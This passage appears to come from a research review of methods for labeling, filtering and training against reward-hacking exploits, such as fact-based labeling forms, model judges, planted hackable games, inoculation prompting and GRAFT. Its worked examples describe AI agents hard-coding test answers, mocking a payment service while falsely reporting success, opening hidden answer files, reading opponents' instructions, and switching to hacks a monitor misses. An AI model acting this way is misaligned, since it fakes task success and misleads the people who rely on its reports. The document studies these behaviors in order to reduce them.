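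Labelers can report doubt only if the form has an option for it. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. If raters must choose between yes and no, people and model judges may resolve the same ambiguity in different directions. In an experiment with five commercial models that rated toxic comments, the usual selection method picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

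Comparisons between studies need the same care. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, and avoided comparing numbers from different papers when differences in method changed what the numbers measured. They treat METR's cases of reward hacking as examples from particular tasks, not as estimates of how common reward hacking is.

Separate counts for each kind of behavior are easier to reuse than one overall rate. Quan and colleagues sorted their combined data from eleven datasets into six categories of behavior. If a developer sorted a training collection this way and published separate counts for heuristic solutions, deleted tests and hard-coded answers, readers could add up the ones they consider exploits and work out the quantilizer's limit for their own definition.

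## Which methods make labels more consistent, or need fewer of them?

Publishing separate counts lets readers apply their own definition to existing labels. Labelers can make this easier by recording the facts about each text, so that a program can apply a stated rule to decide whether the text is exploitative.

### Facts first, verdict second

A labeling form for the six-line payment test could ask what the programmer did, what the colleague asked for and permitted, what the programmer disclosed, and who relied on the result. Suppose two labelers fill in this form, one with only the test file and the other with the ticket and the project's log as well.

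| Question | Test file only | Test file, ticket and log |
|---|---|---|
| What did the programmer do? | Tested checkout() with a mock payment service | The same, and wrote no connection to the real service |
| What did the colleague ask for? | Cannot tell | A working connection, and a test showing that payments work |
| Did anyone permit a mock instead? | Cannot tell | No |
| Did the programmer disclose the substitution? | Cannot tell | No, the log entry mentions only a passing test |
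| Who relied on the result? | Cannot tell | The colleague, who marked the job as done |
| Verdict under the rule | Cannot tell | Exploit |

Under this rule, a text shows an exploit if the work replaces what somebody asked for, nobody permitted that, the programmer did not disclose it, and somebody relied on the result. If any answer shows that a condition is false, the text is legitimate. If none does but some answers are missing, the verdict is "cannot tell".

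On a form with only "yes" and "no", the first labeler would probably have called the test ordinary and the second would have called it an exploit. That would have looked like a disagreement about what an exploit is, although they differed only because one of them hadn't seen the ticket.

The developer can also change the rule without having anyone reread the texts. If a new rule counts a substitution as an exploit even when the programmer admits it, a program can recompute every verdict from the recorded answers.

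"Cannot tell" should have two versions, one for a missing fact and one for an unclear rule. The six lines need the first, since the labeler lacks a fact, and the developer can settle the payment test by finding the ticket. The second fits the agent that adds a line to satisfy a faulty test accepting only 3 and 7. A labeler may know every fact in that case and still not know whether the rule should count the agent's change as exploitative, so the developer has to decide.

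Labelers can also give graded answers. Of the 1,000 identical copies of the payment test, 300 came from exploits. If labelers mark each copy as 0.3, the labels add up to the correct total of 300, whereas identical yes-or-no labels would add up to 0 or 1,000. But labelers need evidence for the 0.3, such as a sample of copies whose tickets survive.

Asking more questions also gives labelers more chances to disagree. If two labelers agree on each of the five answers 95% of the time, and their agreement on one answer is independent of the others, they agree on all five only 77% of the time. But the developer can see which question causes the disagreement and rewrite it.

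### What misleads model judges

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* gives some support for recording facts separately. Its dataset, TRACE, contains 517 records of coding agents, 249 of them legitimate, and sorts the hacks into 54 categories. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records to the researchers' specifications. Three engineers then checked them, recording separately whether there was a hack, what kind it was, and how hard it was to find. The engineers agreed slightly less on whether there was a hack (a kappa of 0.78) than on what kind it was.

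Model judges did worse, partly because when a user failed to notice a hack and accepted the work, they often treated the acceptance as permission and called the record legitimate. On the form above, that acceptance belongs under reliance, where it counts against the agent. Judges also tended to excuse agents that disclosed their inefficient code or excessive tool use. Whether disclosure is an excuse depends on the rule, and a form with a separate answer for it would let the developer decide.

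Some of the judges' errors are disagreements about the definition of reward hacking. TRACE's categories include copying blocks of code instead of writing a loop, and padding code with comments. Judges often described poorly built solutions as bad engineering rather than reward hacking. The researchers counted this as a mistake, but many programmers would agree with the judges.

TRACE also has a category called "test mocking", which covers replacing the test itself with a stub that always succeeds. The six-line payment test is a real test run against a mock service, so it doesn't clearly fit the category, despite the name.

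### Judging records in groups

The researchers also had models judge records singly and in groups of five or ten. GPT-5.2, the best judge, had a "detection rate" of 45% on single records and 63% in groups. This rate is an F1 score, so it reflects false alarms as well as missed hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from larger groups, improving by 34 percentage points. When judging single records, it never flagged a legitimate one but missed most of the hacks.

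Comparing records probably helps because a judge can see what ordinary work looks like. Judges named the kind of hack more accurately when a group contained more legitimate records. Comparison suits reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at each task and a judge can read them together.

This grouping method is harder to apply to a web collection. If 1% of documents are exploits, a random group of ten contains none about 90% of the time. The smallest share of hacks the researchers tried was 10%. A document's label could also depend on which other documents are in its group, which would add a new source of inconsistency.

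Some of the inconsistency is noise. When the same model judged the same records three times, its verdicts agreed about 90% of the time, roughly as often as the verdicts of three different models did. For hacks that manipulate coding style, repeated runs agreed only 70% of the time. Running a judge several times and averaging the answers should reduce this noise, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

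### Marking passages instead of documents

A web page about software testing might contain one paragraph that recommends deleting failing tests. A document-level filter has to keep or remove the entire page, but a finer filter could remove only that paragraph.

Rathi and Radford's token-level filter works this way for medical text. They labeled their sample using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features that people can often interpret. They picked 600 features related to medicine and counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then added neighboring tokens with weaker signs of medical content, so the label covered "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

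The experiments tested two ways of using the marks. In one, the model could still read the marked tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced the marked tokens, so the model could not read them either. For the same loss of medical knowledge, marking tokens damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did.

Rathi and Radford trained a token classifier by labeling whole sentences or documents and giving every token inside the same label. It was only slightly worse than a classifier trained on individually labeled tokens.

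The researchers tested the method only on medical knowledge, not on exploits, though they expect the results to extend to filtering text that encourages misaligned behavior. With exploits, it can also be unclear which passages to mark. Suppose a document contains the colleague's request for a real connection, the six-line mock and the false report that payments work. If the developer marks the mock, the model loses an example of a useful test. If the developer marks only the report, the model still learns to write a mock when asked for a real connection.

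### Planting exploits that a program can check

Researchers can avoid judging exploits after the fact if they build the opportunities themselves. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in 21 text games. In Wordle, for example, an agent must guess a five-letter word but can also explore a set of files, one of which contains the answer. If the agent opens that file, a program records a hack.

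Five of the games, including Wordle, also have a planted bug. Wordle's bug makes the game accept shorter words and fill in the missing letters correctly. In two-player games, an agent can read its opponent's secret instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.

The labels are consistent because the same action always gets the same label. Across 12 models, agents hacked in an average of 17% of runs, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate depended heavily on what the researchers had planted. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but opened a hidden solution in only 10%.

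The labels are consistent because they rely on a list of forbidden acts, so they have the weaknesses of any definition by list. The instructions for Wordle explain the rules of the game but don't prohibit reading other files. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open the answer file out of curiosity, but they argue that many hacks were deliberate, because models sometimes discussed the rules before breaking them and usually repeated a hack once they had found it. A weak model may also trigger a bug by accident. The program counts a hack whether or not it was deliberate. It also misses any exploit of a bug that nobody planted, so the original game has to be free of bugs.

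This approach can't label existing human text because it relies on a file the researchers planted and a record of every command. A code repository from 2015 has no marked shortcut planted in it, and usually no record of which files its programmers opened. Countdown-Code's exact check has the same limit, since it works only for a puzzle with a known correct answer. A developer could train a classifier on planted exploits and run it on human text, but Quan and colleagues found that detectors trained on one format can fail on another.

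### Choosing text by its predicted effect

A developer who filters exploits mainly wants to change how the model behaves. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, therefore tried to predict, before training, whether a particular dataset would clearly increase a particular kind of failure in a model. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested each for 16 kinds of failure, including reward hacking.

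Their best method uses four numbers:

- how often that kind of failure appeared in earlier training runs
- how strongly the dataset pushes toward it, according to a model that reads a sample of the data
- how strongly the dataset pushes toward any of the failures
- how often the model already fails in this way

A simple statistical model combines these into a probability. It achieved an AUC of 0.80 on datasets and stronger models it had not seen, compared with 0.65 for the best general-purpose model simply asked for a forecast.

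Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to help a classifier choose which examples to remove. In a test mixture, half of the examples were ordinary, a quarter flattered the user, and a quarter contained deliberately weak answers to coding questions. The classifier made better choices with the forecasts than without them, partly because it missed fewer of the weak coding answers. Forecasts may therefore help find exploits, which can also look like honest but mediocre work.

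The results on real data were less clear. The researchers filtered 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public training set, and fine-tuned four models on what was left. On multiple-choice questions, the forecast-based filter led to less misalignment than the plain classifier in three models and tied with it in the fourth. Compared with deleting the same number of examples at random, the results were mixed. They also tested GPT-4.1 in longer, open-ended conversations:

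| What the researchers removed | Increase in misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13 |
| Examples chosen by the plain classifier | 0.12 |
| Examples chosen with the forecasts | 0.09 |
| A random half | 0.21 |

The margin of error for the forecast-based filter overlapped the result for removing nothing, so it may not have helped at all.

Forecasting still requires judgments about what counts as misaligned. To measure reward hacking, the researchers used questions with one answer that they considered misaligned. In one, a student plans to judge the AI's advice by the number of relevant references in a paper, and the misaligned answer is to add references whether or not they are relevant. They discarded questions that seemed ambiguous or that leading models often got "wrong", which probably removed the cases people would disagree about. The classifier still has to decide whether each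 example shows the predicted failure.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) takes a related approach during reinforcement learning. It clusters a model's attempts by their gradients, which describe how each attempt would change the model in training. This worked well early on but became less accurate once more than 90% of attempts were hacks, because the clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size. It might be less accurate for the same reason in a collection where 99% of texts are legitimate.

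### Tagging text during pretraining

Conditioning keeps exploitative text in the training data but tags it to show the model what kind of text it is. In an early test, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of training a model on text that included undesirable material. Conditioning gave the best balance between good behavior and general ability, and it worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback.

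In Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a program scored each sentence or line for toxicity, personal information or compliance with PEP8, a style guide for Python. The researchers put a "good" marker in front of segments that scored better than a cutoff and a "bad" marker in front of the rest. To generate text, they gave the trained model the "good" marker as its starting point and blocked it from producing the "bad" one.

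This requires a label for every segment, so missed exploits cause the same problem as in filtering. Suppose the classifier from the invented collection of a million documents supplies the tags. It would tag 938,500 documents as good, including 1,000 clear exploits, and these are the same documents the filter would have kept. False positives should do less damage than in filtering, because the model still reads the 48,500 legitimate documents tagged as bad. But it may associate what it learns from them with the "bad" tag, and use it less when the developer asks for good text.

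*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) applies a similar idea to knowledge that could be used for harm. The model learns to answer hazardous questions only after a special marker and to refuse without it. The software that runs the model adds the marker, so users can't type it themselves. The study did not test exploits.

A tag can also record how a text was evaluated, which is easier to establish than whether the text is exploitative. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tags training examples this way so that the model can learn how weak and strong evaluations differ. A developer usually knows whether an answer passed only three visible tests or also a careful review. The evidence so far is two deliberately small experiments.

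### Asking for the exploit during training

*Inoculation prompting* replaces individual tags with an instruction. The developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, then leaves it out when people use the model. The developer hopes the model will connect the behavior with the instruction and not adopt it as a habit.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on programming answers that all hard-coded the result of a visible test. The model learned to hard-code answers when the training prompts were ordinary. When those prompts also included an instruction to write code that works only on the given test, the model later hard-coded less and solved more problems correctly. Two of the four instructions left it better at solving problems than before training. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use C#, worked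 much worse.

This is consistent with the experiment in which GPT-4o-mini learned to hack from honest answers, but only when the training examples left out the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

Wichers and colleagues also mention *recontextualization*, a version for reinforcement learning by Azarbal and colleagues. The model answers one prompt, and the developer then trains it on that answer paired with a different prompt. For example, the model might answer an ordinary request, and the training example might pair that answer with a request for a hack.

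Neither method needs a label for each example, because the developer can add the same instruction to all of them. Wichers and colleagues found that adding it to clean examples did not significantly reduce performance on the trained tasks, although in one case the model became worse at following other instructions. But the developer has to know the unwanted behavior in advance and describe it well. In a test involving flattery, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the instruction much less effective.

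Results in reinforcement learning have varied. On the Countdown-Code puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues told two models about the loophole during training. The models used it nearly every time, but almost never after the instruction was removed. Ward and colleagues used the same puzzle with their own instructions and found that inoculation reduced hacking without eliminating it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also cites work that found partial protection, and reports that Anthropic used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

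Inoculation is appealing partly because it can stop hacking from leading to worse behavior, even when it doesn't stop the hacking. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes an experiment in which models that learned to hack also became misaligned in other ways. Telling the models that hacking was acceptable removed the wider misalignment, although they still learned to hack. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), inoculated models that hacked scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack.

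### When the behavior comes back

An inoculated model has still learned the behavior, and some prompts can bring it out. Tan and colleagues' separate paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tested models whose training data paired insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The models behaved well by default, but telling them "You are evil" brought the misalignment back, and telling them to write secure code also did so to some extent.

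*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on three datasets. Harmless prompts that resembled the training instruction could trigger misalignment, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker, but did not disappear, when models were trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning. This could matter for coding agents, because an ordinary request to make the tests pass without shortcuts looks somewhat like an inoculation instruction.

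Diluting bad examples with good ones has a similar weakness, because the model can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad examples. When a fifth of GPT-4o's fine-tuning examples contained insecure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues asked it to answer in a code template like those in the training data, 22% of its answers were misaligned. An imperfect filter also leaves some exploits among the good examples, so a developer who tests the filtered model only on ordinary questions could miss what it learned from them.

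### A small set of clean examples

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced this problem with a small number of labels. They selected examples that were clearly free of the unwanted behavior, repeated them often, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. They added the inoculation instruction to all other examples. Repetition raised the clean examples' share from 5% of the data to 25% of the examples used in training. Across six pairs of wanted and unwanted behaviors, this method produced less unwanted behavior under ordinary prompts than inoculating everything did, and on average it preserved more of the wanted behavior.

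They also tested the effect of wrong labels. Putting bad examples in the clean set made the unwanted behavior much more common, but putting clean examples in the inoculated group made little difference. A developer can therefore put every doubtful example in the inoculated group.

Choosing a clean set is easier than labeling a whole collection, but the set still has to include the behavior the model should learn. In one experiment, the model was supposed to learn to answer in French but not to write in capitals. It learned little French when the clean examples were not in French. Similarly, labelers who can't see the tickets might leave every mock out of the clean set. Mocks would then appear in training only next to an instruction to cheat, and the model might avoid them in ordinary tests.

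None of the six pairs involved exploits, and most of the training examples showed the unwanted behavior. In web text, exploits are rare.

### Using labels that miss some exploits

When Ward and colleagues penalized the hacks that their monitor caught, the model switched to a hack that the monitor missed. Their alternative, GRAFT, adds two sets of new parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Flagged attempts change only one set, while all other attempts change both. After training, the researchers delete the set that learned from the flagged attempts. Flagging an attempt doesn't change its reward, so the model gains nothing by switching to a hack that the monitor misses.

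On the Countdown-Code puzzle, deleting those parameters reduced every kind of hacking to nearly zero. The model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers added the same parameters but ignored the monitor's flags, the model still hacked in about 22% of attempts after the deletion, so the labels helped even though they were incomplete.

GRAFT also needs some training tasks that can't be hacked, so that the remaining parameters work on their own. Someone has to choose those tasks and decide what the monitor should flag. If the monitor flags a legitimate attempt by mistake, the attempt trains only the parameters that the researchers later delete, so most of its training value is lost, as it would be with a filter.

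### What must a person still decide?

| Method | What a person must still decide |
|---|---|
| Recording facts separately | Which combinations of facts count as an exploit |
| Judging records in groups | What the judge should look for, and which records to compare |
| Marking passages | What counts as an exploit, and where it starts and ends |
| Planting exploits | Which actions to make possible and count |
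| Forecasting effects | Which behaviors are failures, and which test answers show them |
| Tagging during pretraining | How to score each passage, and where to set the cutoff |
| Inoculation and recontextualization | Which behavior to describe, and in what words |
| A small clean set | Which examples are clearly legitimate |
| Removable parameters | What the monitor should flag, and which tasks can't be hacked |

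Adding texts about well-behaved AI also avoids labeling the rest of the collection, but their writers have to decide what counts as good behavior.

The faulty test that accepts only 3 and 7 is a problem for all of these methods. A developer who tags text has to choose a tag for the agent that adds a line to satisfy the test, and one who uses inoculation has to decide whether the instruction describes that kind of line. With a small clean set, the developer can leave the example in the inoculated group without deciding whether it is an exploit. But the model may then learn to avoid such lines unless someone asks for them, much as if the developer had labeled them exploits.
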